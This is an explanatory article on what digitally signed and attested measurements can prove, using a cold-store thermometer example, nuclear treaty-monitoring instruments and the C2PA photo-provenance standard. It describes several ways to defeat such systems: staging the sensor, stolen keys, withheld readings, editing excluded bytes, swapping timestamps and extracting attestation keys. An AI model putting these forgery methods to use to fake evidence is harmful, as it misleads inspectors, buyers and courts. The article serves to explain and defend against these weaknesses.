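# What signed and attested measurements can and cannot prove

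## From an event in the world to a signed record

A signed measurement is a reading, such as a temperature or a photograph, that carries a digital signature from the device that took it. The signature lets someone check which device the reading came from and whether it has changed since, without trusting the people who stored and forwarded the file. Some devices can also supply signed evidence about the software they were running, which is called attestation. Engineers have worked on such instruments for nuclear inspectors for decades, and some cameras now sign photographs as they take them.

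People who rely on signed measurements are usually elsewhere when the measurements are taken. An inspector in Vienna has to decide whether a spent fuel assembly in Sweden can go to final disposal, or a buyer has to decide whether a load of chilled food is fit to sell. Each has to judge the fuel or the food from a file. Several steps lead from the physical object to that file, and cryptography protects only some of them.

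### Hashes, keys, signatures, certificates and attestation

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a published rule computes from a file of any size. Changing one digit in the file changes the hash completely. For rules still considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A private key and a public key are two linked numbers. The device signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can have the public key, because it is used only to check signatures and nobody can work out the private key from it. Baldwin (2016), in *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*, asked how inspectors could trust an unattended instrument that measures spent nuclear fuel, and treated the secrecy of the private key as critical. Anyone who obtains a copy can sign invented data, and the check will pass.

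A digital signature is a value that the device computes with its private key from the data, or in practice from a hash of the data. A verifier, the person or program checking the signature, uses the device's public key to test whether the data and signature belong together. Signing does not hide the data, so anyone can still read it. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) write in the US federal specification, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, that signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes and authenticate the signer, and that a recipient can use one to show a third party who signed. None of these uses involves checking the data against what it describes.

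IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes a certificate as a signed statement in which an authority binds a public key to an identity, for instance "this key belongs to thermometer 0417". A verifier who trusts the authority can then accept keys from thousands of devices without prior contact with any of them.

Attestation is signed evidence from a device about its hardware and the software it is running. It often includes a hash of the program, which the verifier compares with the hash of the approved version.

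### One thermometer in a cold store

In an invented example, a wholesaler keeps forty pallets of chilled food in a cold store. One thermometer hangs on the back wall. It has a metal probe, a converter that turns the probe's electrical signal into a number, and a chip that holds a private key. From 20:00 to 06:00 the thermometer takes a reading every ten minutes and signs it together with the time and a running count. In the morning a buyer receives 61 signed readings. The highest is 4.1 °C, and every signature is valid. The wholesaler claims that all the stock stayed at or below 5 °C overnight, and the buyer accepts this.

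Seven links lie between the food and that acceptance, and each can break while the others hold.

1. The chain starts with the fact of interest, here the temperature of the stock through the night. This can go wrong before any device is involved, if nobody has said what "the temperature of the stock" means. The air around a box, the surface of the food and the middle of it warm up at different speeds.

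2. Some physical signal has to get from that fact to the sensor. The probe exchanges heat with the air at the back wall, and if the cooling unit blows on that wall, the probe stays cold while the pallets by the door warm up. Someone can also arrange this deliberately, which is staging.

3. The converter turns the signal into digits. A converter that has drifted since its last calibration might give 4.1 when the tip of the probe is at 5.6. Baldwin notes that only a digital message can carry a signature, so analog data need converting first. Any error that enters at this point gets signed along with everything else.

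4. The chip signs the number. If someone has copied the private key, they can produce readings that the thermometer never took.

5. The readings sit in a memory and then travel to the buyer, perhaps through the wholesaler's own server. Changing one of them would make its signature fail. Deleting the six readings from 02:00 to 02:50 would leave 55 valid ones, and only a buyer who looks at the running count would notice. Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, lists such a counter among the trust principles for a family of treaty-monitoring sensors.

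6. The verifier checks the signatures. With the wrong public key in hand, the buyer's software will happily approve an impostor's readings. Baldwin's remedy is to collect the key through a trusted channel, for example by visiting the instrument when it is first set up.

7. Someone draws a conclusion. The buyer has 61 numbers from one spot on one wall and concludes something about forty pallets, which may or may not be reasonable.

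The network that monitors for nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses a chain of this kind, described in Sandia National Laboratories' slides *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). A security token at each station generates the key pair, the public key goes to a certificate authority, and a signature accompanies each frame of data. The International Data Centre checks the signatures and excludes any data that fail the check from its event detection. The equipment stands in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, which the centre also monitors.

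In the slides, all of this counts as one of two factors. The other is geophysics, where analysts watch the background for sudden changes and compare each station's signal with the rest of the network. The designers had good reason to want both, because if somebody drove a heavy lorry past one seismometer, every signature would still be valid but the other stations would record no matching signal.

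### Three statements that people run together

When someone calls a reading "verified", they may mean that the record is unaltered, that the device was genuine and working as designed, or that the world was as the record suggests. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A signature is best at showing that a record has not been altered. Changing a single bit of the data or the signature makes the check fail. In the cold store, if the check passes, the 4.1 on the buyer's screen is the same 4.1 that the chip signed. If the number was already wrong when it reached the chip, the chip signs the wrong number and the check still passes.

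It is harder to prove that the device was genuine and working, because a valid signature can come from an instrument that somebody has opened. Baldwin wants the whole instrument inside an enclosure that shows any breach. If inspectors find signs of one, they can trust no reading released since the last clean inspection, even if its signature is valid, because they have to assume that the intruder took the key. The instruments he reviewed were hard to enclose this way because each had a detector under water, electronics outside the pool and a cable between them. A false signal fed into the cable would be signed as if it were real.

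The instrument may also have been built to give false readings. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, distinguish ordinary flaws from a "hidden switch", a covert feature built in for advantage. Testing an instrument on known samples will show that it is badly designed, badly made or broken, but cannot reveal a hidden feature that only a particular trigger sets off. Baldwin's example is Volkswagen's engine software, which changed the way a car ran during emissions tests. A thermometer programmed never to report more than 4.9 °C after 20:00 would pass every test the buyer ran at lunchtime, but would sign false readings at night whenever the temperature was higher than that.

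Attestation helps by identifying the program, but someone still has to read the program and check that it doesn't falsify the measurements. Detecting tampering in the hardware is still a research problem. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a physical challenge-and-response test that exercises several components of a measuring system at once, and demonstrates it on a gamma-ray spectrometer.

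Even when the record is intact and the instrument works perfectly, signed data can be, as Baldwin writes, "bit-for-bit correct" and "utterly untrue". Some of the fuel measurements in his report depend on a source of californium, a radioactive metal, placed outside the instrument. If someone swapped it for a source of different strength, the results would mislead. He also describes a more mundane case, in which a fuel assembly is only partly inserted in the device. A person standing there would probably notice, but an unattended instrument needs independent confirmation of the position.

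The word "true" causes some of the confusion. Earlier in the same report, Baldwin writes that data authentication lets the user believe "that the data are true", referring to integrity and origin. There, "true" means a faithful copy of the instrument's output, but in the later passage it means a correct account of the fuel. Sales brochures are at least as likely to mix the two meanings as a specialist report on this problem.

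For the cold store, the distance between record and world can be written as a small sum. The claim is that for every item *i* in the stock, and every moment *t* from 20:00 to 06:00, the temperature *T_i(t)* was at most 5 °C. The buyer has 61 numbers, the highest of them 4.1. Let *e* be the most by which the tip of the probe could have been warmer than its reading. Let *d* be the most by which any item, at any moment of the night, could have been warmer than the highest temperature the tip had when a reading was taken. Then

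*T_i(t)* ≤ 4.1 + *e* + *d*

and the readings support the claim if the right-hand side is no more than 5. With *e* at 0.3 °C, *d* can be at most 0.6 °C.

A calibration certificate might give the buyer *e*. The claim is about the food, but the signature covers only a number from one probe and gives neither *e* nor *d*. *d* is harder to determine because it depends on where the door is, how the pallets stand, how warm the food was when it arrived, what happened between readings, and whether all forty pallets were in the room. A pallet that spent two hours of the night on the loading dock is part of the stock, but the probe measured nothing about it during that time.

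### Equipment and data in arms control

This is familiar to people who verify treaties. Typically, a host country declares something about its nuclear material, and a monitoring party checks the declaration with instruments inside the host's buildings. The host often supplies the instrument, which must conceal classified details and may show the monitors only a red or green light. In *Arms Control, Disarmament Verification and Authentication*, Nicholas, MacArthur and Budlong Sylvester ask why the monitors should believe the lights if the host has a reason to cheat.

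One early line of work focused on the data. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a 1988 paper from Sandia, assumes that a data acquisition system exists and that a cheat can only forge, modify or resend its output. It then develops a scheme in which forging data undetected would require all the parties to collude, and claims to have a complete technical solution to trustworthy treaty verification. That may well be right for the problem as posed, but the initial assumption excludes cases where someone has rigged the instrument or the scene it measures.

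Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) warn in *Authentication Procedures* that "authentication" had two meanings. Americans used it for work on the equipment to make sure that it gives correct results. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, used it for checking that data are valid, and called the work on equipment "vulnerability assessment".

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) still treats authentication and equipment validation separately. Authentication measures assure the agency that information is genuine and comes from the particular equipment. Equipment validation covers whether an instrument meets its design requirements and functions safely and securely. Tolk's *Authentication in Arms Control* (2015) uses "authentication" for both, but divides it into two sets of measures. The first gives confidence that hardware and software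 accurately report on the monitored items. The second gives assurance that the data came from the specified equipment within the designated time window, and that nobody altered them afterwards.

The American definition is more ambitious than either half because it concerns the state of the world. Kouzes and colleagues describe authentication as gaining confidence that the reported information "accurately reflects the true state of the monitored item". Their four basic tenets are narrower and concern only the equipment: a system should be designed for correct operation, assembled as designed, function as designed, and contain no hidden feature that lets undeclared material through. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) repeat the definition in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, then give the monitoring party two things to confirm, the measurement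 system and the data it produces. They do not separately list the item or its surroundings during the measurement.

Baldwin sets five requirements for a trustworthy fuel measurement, including securing the instrument and signing its data. He lists control of the instrument's environment as a separate requirement, because authenticating the data cannot show that the conditions assumed for the measurement held. As of 2016, none of the prototype instruments he reviewed met any of the five requirements.

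## Signing the reading

At 02:10 the thermometer in the cold store measures 4.1 °C. If its chip signed only the characters "4.1", the wholesaler could keep that signature and attach it to a 4.1 from any other night. So the chip has to sign the reading together with its metadata, the details that identify it, which here are the thermometer number (0417), the date and time, the running count and the unit.

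The layout of those details matters. If the program writes the count followed directly by the temperature, reading number 1 at 14.1 °C and reading number 11 at 4.1 °C both become "114.1". The same signature then fits both, so a wholesaler with a warm store could present the first reading as the second. Designers prevent this by giving each field a label or a fixed length.

The chip computes a hash of the whole message and signs the hash with its private key. The thermometer then sends the buyer the message, the signature and its certificate.

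The buyer's software recomputes the hash from the received message and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it. The check may fail because of fraud, but it also fails if a worn memory chip flips a bit or a program resaves a signed photograph at lower quality.

If the signature is valid, the buyer knows which public key it belongs to, but not who owns that key. The certificate names the owner. The software checks the issuing authority's signature on the certificate. If that authority's own certificate came from another authority, the software checks that signature too, and so on until it reaches an authority the buyer already chose to trust. It also checks that the certificate has not expired.

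The last check is whether the authority has revoked the certificate, meaning withdrawn it before it expires, for instance because someone may have copied the private key. The software can download the authority's signed list of revoked certificates (a certificate revocation list, or CRL) or look up this one certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If it does neither, it will accept readings signed with a stolen key until the certificate expires.

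Readings that the thermometer signed before its key was stolen are still good after the key is revoked, but the thief can backdate forged ones. To tell genuine readings from forged ones, the buyer needs evidence of the date that doesn't depend on the key.

### What a forger cannot do

Cryptographers define a secure signature scheme by imagining a forger with generous access. He has the public key, and he can get the device to sign as many messages as he likes, of his own choosing. Call these *m₁* to *m_q*. To win, he has to find a message *m* that is not among them, and a value *s*, such that

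Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = accept

The forger wins even if *m* is gibberish. The scheme is secure if no forger with a feasible amount of computing has more than a negligible chance of winning. This means that without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on data the device has not already signed.

The guarantee depends on the private key staying secret and on the hash function being collision-resistant. If a forger could find a harmless message and a harmful one with the same hash, he could have the device sign the harmless one and attach that signature to the harmful one.

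A valid signature shows the buyer that the chip in thermometer 0417 signed exactly these bytes at least once. The chip may not have signed them last night, because the signature on a message from March stays valid. The signature also doesn't show whether the chip signed other messages that the wholesaler has withheld.

The guarantee doesn't cover anything the device signs on request, since the definition lets the forger request those signatures. A forger who can feed the chip a false number doesn't need to break the cryptography. Buchanan (2026) points out in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that an attacker who compromises a phone can use its key to sign arbitrary files, even though nobody can extract the key.

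It therefore matters how far the data travels inside the device before the device signs it. In Leica and Sony cameras, the image travels along an internal wire from the sensor to the main processor, which signs it. According to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026), an attacker could in principle swap the image on that wire for a synthetic one. Researchers at ETH Zurich have built a chip that signs inside the sensor, which prevents this attack but would require manufacturers to redesign their sensors. Felix Franke, one of its developers, says it is then "barely of any relevance" whether the people and machines that handle the data afterwards are trustworthy. This is true of alterations, but people who handle the data can still leave some of it out.

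Signing photographs at the sensor is difficult because a camera must heavily process the sensor's data to make a viewable picture, and processing changes the bytes. Apple uses two signatures on the iPhone 18 Pro. The phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's cloud servers then develop the picture under an Apple signature, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports. A viewer of the finished picture therefore relies on Apple's servers as well as on the phone. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, quotes the company's promise that people can verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". That wording describes a signature fairly carefully, since it refers to the sensor and not the scene.

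### A treaty sensor and a trustworthy camera

In 1988, Simmons described the result of nearly two decades of work at Sandia National Laboratories on trustworthy data for treaty monitoring. His problem was harder than the cold store's because he assumed that both sides would cheat. The host country and the monitoring party have to rely on the same data source. If only one of them controls the key, the host could forge evidence of compliance or the monitor could forge a violation, and an arbiter couldn't tell which of them was lying.

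*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposes joining two or more authentication channels, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. In the cold store, the wholesaler and the buyer could each install their own signing chip behind the same probe and agree that a reading counts only with both signatures. Neither could then forge a reading alone. If one of them leaked their own key to disown a reading later, the other's signature would still authenticate it.

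Simmons's scheme also lets every participant read all the data. This is valuable to the host, which can check that the sensor sends nothing out of its territory beyond what the treaty allows.

Both chips would sign whatever number the probe gave them, so two chips protect no better than one against someone putting a block of ice next to the probe. Simmons's starting assumption excluded such cases.

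Friedman (1993), in *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images*, applied digital signatures to photography. His patent application for NASA describes a camera in which one processor hashes the image file and a second, secure processor holds the private key and signs the hash. Nobody can read the key out of the secure processor once the camera has left the factory. The matching public key appears on the camera's nameplate, in a coloured border around each picture and in a list kept by the manufacturer. Friedman acknowledged that the credibility of the camera's output becomes an extension of the manufacturer's credibility.

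He gave every camera its own pair of keys. Someone who works out one camera's private key can put valid signatures on altered pictures and discredit that camera, but the others are unaffected. He also suggested that the manufacturer destroy its records of the private keys so that nobody could steal them from the factory.

Friedman also worried about fake checking software. A forger could circulate a program that looks like the real one but always reports a match. He suggested testing the program on a picture known to be altered, or getting three copies from different places and accepting the result most of them give. The second method relies on genuine copies agreeing with each other, which turned out to be a problem for the C2PA software thirty years later.

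In *The trustworthy digital camera*, Friedman (1994) uses "authenticate" to mean making sure that nobody has altered the message or forged the sender's identity. He didn't claim more than that for the camera. He ends the patent application by conceding that it "will always be possible to lie using a photograph", for example with a false perspective or a misleading caption. He meant the invention to stop personal computers from making altered pictures more common.

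### The C2PA record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for attaching signed provenance records to media files. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, and Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI joined its steering committee in 2024. The current version of the specification, 2.4, came out in April 2026, three months after version 2.3, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026).

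A C2PA record, called a manifest, contains assertions, which are labelled statements about the file by whoever made or edited it, for example that a camera captured the picture at a certain place. C2PA requires at least one assertion about actions, which records whether a program created the file or opened it for editing. If the program created content, another field must contain the type of source, so that a photograph and the output of a generative AI model have different values.

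Another assertion contains a hash of the file itself. The camera or program collects the hashes of all the assertions into one block, called the claim, and signs the claim. It can then send a hash of the signature to an outside timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. All of this usually goes into the media file. Anyone with a checking program, which C2PA calls a validator, can test the hashes and signatures and compare the certificate with a list of trusted authorities.

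C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content, but the coalition does not try to judge whether those facts are true. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, validation establishes that the record belongs to the file, has the correct form and has not been tampered with. A record can meet all of these conditions even if a program signed a false claim that a camera took a picture made by an AI model.

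One way to catch a false assertion is to look for a watermark, an invisible pattern that some AI generators put into the image. Nemecek (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, shows that the signed record and the watermark can contradict each other and still both pass, because validators check them separately. He calls that gap "technically straightforward to close".

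C2PA acknowledges that its specification also doesn't protect against someone removing the whole record. A viewer can't infer much from a missing record, because the photograph may be a forgery, may have come from an ordinary camera, or may have lost its record when somebody uploaded it.

### What the 2026 security analysis found

In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and C2PA's product certification programme, and they extend their conclusions to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

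They credit C2PA with only two security claims, that a validator can detect tampering with the record and that it can detect changes to certain bytes of the media file. They add three goals that they consider essential for any such system: the signing device and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators should agree with each other, and a validator should detect a change to any byte of the file. In their judgment, C2PA achieves none of the five. C2PA never adopted the three added goals, so the overall verdict is less informative than the individual demonstrations.

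**Excluded bytes.** The hash in a C2PA record doesn't have to cover the whole file. The signing program can declare an exclusion range, which the hash skips, and anyone can later change the bytes in that range without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's GPS position in such a range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a signed picture from that phone without needing a key, and a certified validator accepted the file and displayed the false location.

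They attribute the exclusions to privacy, because a photographer may want to remove a location after signing, and they propose additional signatures for such removals instead. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, gives another reason. Some file formats contain a checksum that a program must correct after inserting the signed record, so the signature can't cover the checksum. Abolishing exclusions would therefore break those formats.

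More seriously, Buchanan also found that a dishonest signer can exclude so much of a file that the signature no longer covers the picture itself. To demonstrate this, he attached a valid signature and a valid outside timestamp to a photograph of a lottery ticket some hours before the draw. After the draw he edited in the winning numbers, and the signature and timestamp both still passed. Only someone who controls what the device signs can carry out this attack, whereas anyone who received the Pixel picture could have changed its recorded location. As of October 2026, none of the checking tools Buchanan could find flagged anything unusual. He proposes that the specification list exactly which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and that validators reject any file that excludes anything else.

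The signature protects the picture, and the outside timestamp protects the signature. But nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it. Golaszewski and colleagues found this through formal analysis of the protocol, then replaced the timestamp on a real image. The validators displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original.

If the timestamp authority is honest, the new date can only be later than the old one, because the authority stamps what it receives with the current time. The forger can therefore make an old photograph look recent, which is a common way to mislead people about a flood or a riot, but he can't make a new photograph look old this way.

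**Revocation.** C2PA does not require validators to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Those that do must use OCSP, because the specification forbids certificate revocation lists (CRLs). The coalition again cites privacy as the reason, but Golaszewski and colleagues reply that CRLs protect privacy much better. Unlike downloading a full CRL, an OCSP query reveals to the authority which certificate someone is checking.

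C2PA also lets the signing program fetch the certificate's status when it signs and store that status in the record. This helps someone checking the file offline. It doesn't help if the authority learns of the theft a month later, because the stored status will still be good.

### Expiry, disagreement and C2PA's response

Certificates also expire. C2PA says records can validate indefinitely, which a timestamp from before the expiry date is supposed to make possible. But an image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

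They also gave the same files to several validators and got contradictory answers, sometimes even on whether AI had made the image. For an AI image that a Nikon camera had signed, one certified validator reported a valid signature and another reported an invalid one. Friedman's majority vote would be little help, since all the programs are genuine. The researchers blame loose rules, missing information such as the version number, and a certification process that relies largely on what companies report about their own products.

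The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the same certification programme ensures that products "behave consistently and predictably". The contradictory results are stronger evidence than this assurance, because anyone can run a file through two validators and compare the results.

C2PA's news page listed no reply to the study as of late August 2026. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and C2PA version 2.3 incorporate some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their study is a preprint, but its main examples are concrete enough for builders to test on their own systems.

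### Bounding the time of capture

The time in a signed reading is whatever the thermometer's clock showed. If the wholesaler can set the clock, he can have this afternoon's readings signed as last night's. For cameras, Friedman proposed a sealed clock with its own battery, set once at the factory. If the clock failed or someone tampered with it, the camera would fill the date field with Xs. Google also trusts the Pixel 10 to keep its own time. Buchanan is highly sceptical of this, though he has not tested it.

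Evidence from outside the device can put limits on when a reading was signed. To set the earliest possible time, the thermometer includes in its signed message a random number that a public service has just published. Nobody could have known the number beforehand, so the chip must have signed the message after the number was published. The buyer could send their own random number instead, but a third party would then have to trust that the buyer had not leaked it early.

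To set the later limit, the thermometer sends a hash of its signed message to a timestamp authority, which signs the hash together with the current time. The message must have existed by then. If the service published the random number at 02:10:00 and the authority stamped the hash at 02:10:08, the chip signed within those eight seconds.

The later limit is stronger evidence about the time of capture than the earlier one. A reading that existed by 02:10:08 must have been captured by then, whatever the device was doing. The random number shows only that the device *signed* the reading after 02:10:00. A rigged thermometer could store an acceptable reading of 3.5 °C on Tuesday and sign it on Thursday with Thursday's number. To conclude that the capture also happened after 02:10:00, the buyer has to know that the program takes a fresh reading after the number arrives.

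A builder should also put evidence of time inside the signed data where possible, so that nobody can swap it, as they can in C2PA. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest signed assertions that carry timestamps. *Content Provenance Profile (CPP) Core* (Kamimura, 2026) would go further by requiring outside timestamps for every record of a media capture, but it is an experimental draft from one company, not a standard.

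### Forty missing readings

Suppose the thermometer now takes one reading a minute from 20:00 to 06:00, or 601 readings counting both ends. The thermometer is new, so its running count starts at 1. Someone leaves the door open at about 02:00, and the wholesaler deletes the 40 readings from 02:10 to 02:49. The buyer receives 561 readings, all with valid signatures and none above 4.1 °C.

The reading at 02:09 has the count 370 and the next one, at 02:50, has the count 411. The counts should differ by 1 but differ by 41, so 40 readings are missing. The buyer can tell this from the signed counts, without knowing how often the thermometer was supposed to measure.

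The count and the time together reveal more than either does alone:

| What happened | Counts the buyer receives | Times the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler withheld 02:10 to 02:49 | 1 to 370, then 411 to 601 | Gap from 02:09 to 02:50 |
| Someone switched the thermometer off for those minutes | 1 to 561, no gap | Gap from 02:09 to 02:50 |
| The wholesaler withheld the last 40 readings | 1 to 561, no gap | Nothing after 05:20 |

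Readings missing from the end of the record are the easiest to overlook, because the remaining counts have no gap. To notice, the buyer has to know that a reading was due at 06:00, or wait for the next evening, when the count resumes at 602. All of this assumes that nobody can reset the counter. If the wholesaler could set it back to 370 and run the thermometer in a colder room with a false clock, he could fill the gap with new signed readings.

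A hash chain makes such substitutions harder. Each record includes the hash of the one before it:

*h_n* = Hash(*m_n*, *h_(n−1)*)

Here *m_n* is reading number *n* with its metadata, and the chip signs *h_n*. Record 411 depends on *h_410*, which depends on all the readings before it. If the wholesaler later claims to have found the 40 missing readings on an old memory card, the buyer can compute the chain from *h_370* through the recovered readings and check whether it ends at the same *h_410*, which it won't if the readings were invented.

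Because the readings are chained, one outside timestamp on *h_601* shows that all 601 existed by that time. Similarly, a public random number in record 1 shows that the chip signed all the later records after that number was published. One of each dates the readings only to a ten-hour window, so a builder who wants to date each reading to within about an hour would add both every hour. The timestamp also protects earlier readings if the key is stolen, because a thief who rewrites January's readings in March gets a different *h_601* from the one that the authority stamped in January.

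If the wholesaler runs two thermometers and submits only the colder record, that record will still be complete, so neither counters nor chains will reveal the second thermometer. The buyer can prevent this by agreeing with the wholesaler beforehand which thermometer to use.

Once the buyer has found the gap, they have to decide how much it matters. The missing readings are only 6.7% of the night, but the wholesaler chose which ones to remove, so the other 93.3% are a poor guide to them. What helps is knowing how fast the air at the probe can warm and cool. Say it can do either at no more than 0.1 °C a minute, and that the readings on both sides of the gap are 3.9 °C. In the worst case the air warms for half of the 41 minutes and cools for the other half, so the peak is

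3.9 + 0.1 × 41/2 = 5.95 °C

before any allowance for the thermometer's own error. The wholesaler's limit was 5 °C, so the record no longer supports his claim.

A shorter gap could be harmless. In the earlier calculation, an instrument error of 0.3 °C left 0.6 °C for everything else that could make the food warmer than the highest reading, 4.1 °C. If the buyer needs 0.4 °C of that to allow for the distance between the probe and the pallets, 0.2 °C remains, so the air at the probe may reach 4.3 °C during a gap. If the air starts at 3.9 °C and the rates are the same, readings can be up to eight minutes apart, which means seven in a row can be missing.

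## Attesting the device that signs

If the wholesaler replaces the program in thermometer 0417 with one that subtracts two degrees from every reading, the signatures, the count and the hash chain will all still pass. The buyer needs evidence about the program itself, from a part of the thermometer that the program doesn't control. Remote attestation is a way to get that evidence from a distance.

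### The parties

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the attestation vocabulary of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The attester is the device being examined. It produces evidence, a set of claims about its hardware and software. A verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result, which a relying party uses to make a decision.

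In the cold store, the thermometer is the attester and the buyer is the relying party. The verifier can be the buyer's own software or a laboratory the buyer pays. The manufacturer is the endorser, which vouches that the thermometer can collect claims and sign them securely. It is also the reference value provider, which supplies the expected values for those claims, such as the hash of the approved program. The wholesaler has no role in this scheme, even though the thermometer is in his building.

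### From switching on to a verdict

Attestation has to start from something the buyer trusts without proof, called the root of trust. In the thermometer, this is a small program in read-only memory and a security chip that holds a private key for signing attestation reports. The device can't produce evidence about these parts, so the buyer has to rely on the manufacturer's claims about them.

When someone switches the thermometer on, the read-only program runs first. Before it starts the next program, the bootloader, it computes the bootloader's hash and passes it to the security chip. The bootloader does the same for the program that takes the temperature before starting it. Engineers call this hashing and recording "measuring" the software. A rigged program can't prevent the chip from recording its hash, because that happens before the program runs.

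The chip keeps these hashes in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If the register contains *R* and the next program has the hash *x*, the new content is

*R_new* = Hash(*R*, *x*)

The register resets to 0 at every restart. If the bootloader has the hash *b* and the approved temperature program has the hash *p*, the register ends up at Hash(Hash(0, *b*), *p*). A rigged program produces a different value. Once running, it can add more hashes, but it can't feasibly find one that brings the register to the approved value.

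A common chip of this kind is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM doesn't examine software and depends on another component to supply the values. If the read-only program has a flaw that makes it pass on false hashes, the chip will sign them.

The buyer's software now sends the thermometer a new random number. The security chip signs a report containing this number and the content of the register. Without the random number, the wholesaler could save a good report on Monday, install the rigged program on Tuesday and send Monday's report to anyone who asked.

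To appraise the report, the buyer's software uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then checks the signature and the random number, and compares the register with the reference values. Several values can be acceptable, for instance if the buyer still allows an older version of the program until the end of the month.

The buyer also has to tie the attestation report to the readings. Otherwise the wholesaler could use an untouched thermometer to answer the challenges and a rigged one to record the temperatures. One solution is for the chip to create a key pair for signing readings, include the public key in the report, and let only the approved program use the private key. A valid signature then shows that a reading passed through that program.

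All this works for a buyer who can send a challenge every morning, but someone looking at a photograph can't challenge the camera that took it two years ago. For such cases, Birkholz and colleagues describe a "passport model", in which the device presents its evidence to a verifier in advance and receives a result that it can show to others. Camera certificates work roughly this way. An authority decides whether to give a camera a certificate, and everyone who later checks one of its pictures relies on that decision, even if the camera's software has changed since.

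### What a pass establishes

If the report passes, the buyer knows that a chip of the expected kind started this particular code when the thermometer was last switched on, but not whether the code is correct. Volkswagen's emissions software came from the manufacturer, so attestation would have identified it as genuine.

A hash taken at start-up also doesn't show what happened later. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over the running program, the register keeps its approved value until the next restart.

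Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might trust a device on its own premises but not the same model in someone else's hands. In 2025, university researchers demonstrated two such attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, on Intel server processors. They attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and recovered keys that the server uses to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can produce passing reports for software that isn't running under the processor's protection. Intel says this protection doesn't cover physical attacks. Thermometers and cameras contain other chips, but their owners can also work on them undisturbed for as long as they like.

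A buyer can limit the damage by accepting only the key of thermometer 0417, rather than every key the manufacturer vouches for. A key extracted from another thermometer of the same make is then useless to the wholesaler.

### The path from the sensor to the signer

Even approved code on an intact chip can only sign the numbers that reach it. In the thermometer, a number travels from the converter along a wire to the processor, where a driver (the software that operates the sensor) puts it into memory for the temperature program to collect. Until the chip signs it, someone who can get at any of these places can replace it. Noori and Shepherd (2026), in *SensorGuard-RV*, collect cases from other devices:

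| Place | What researchers or manufacturers found |
|---|---|
| Wire between sensor and processor | Manipulated traffic from a phone's fingerprint sensor allowed more failed attempts than the phone's limit |
| Sensor settings | Injected commands changed the operating mode or sampling rate of sensors in drones |
| Driver | A flaw in Bosch's sensor software let a fake or compromised sensor corrupt readings in memory |
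| Operating system | A helper service on Android let malicious apps inject sensor data that other apps then used |
| Protected memory | Insecure default settings on some NXP processors let ordinary software bypass the memory protection |

Attestation can help detect tampering with the driver and the operating system if the start-up process hashes them too. It doesn't detect tampering with the wire, because the wholesaler can unplug the probe and connect a small circuit that always sends a signal for 3 °C without changing the hash of any program in the thermometer.

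### Trusted sensors since 2010

Researchers have tried to shorten the unprotected part of this path since phones began to collect data for other people. Two designs appeared at the same workshop in 2010. Noori and Shepherd recount that Gilbert and colleagues used a TPM to attest the software that collects and processes a phone's sensor data. Saroiu and Wolman compared signing in an isolated program on the phone with building a TPM into the sensor. In 2012, Liu and colleagues built a working sensor attestation system that also covered the sensor's configuration, since a thermometer with the wrong calibration setting can give readings as misleading as one running the wrong program.

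Many later designs put the sensor software in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the ordinary operating system can't read or alter. Software in that area can average, crop or convert the data before signing it, but the buyer has to trust all of that software. VERSA (2022) reduces how much the buyer has to trust by using a small, formally verified hardware monitor that lets only authorised routines read the sensor. APEX (2020) deals with programs that change after start-up by proving that a particular program ran and produced a particular output, even if an attacker controls the software around it.

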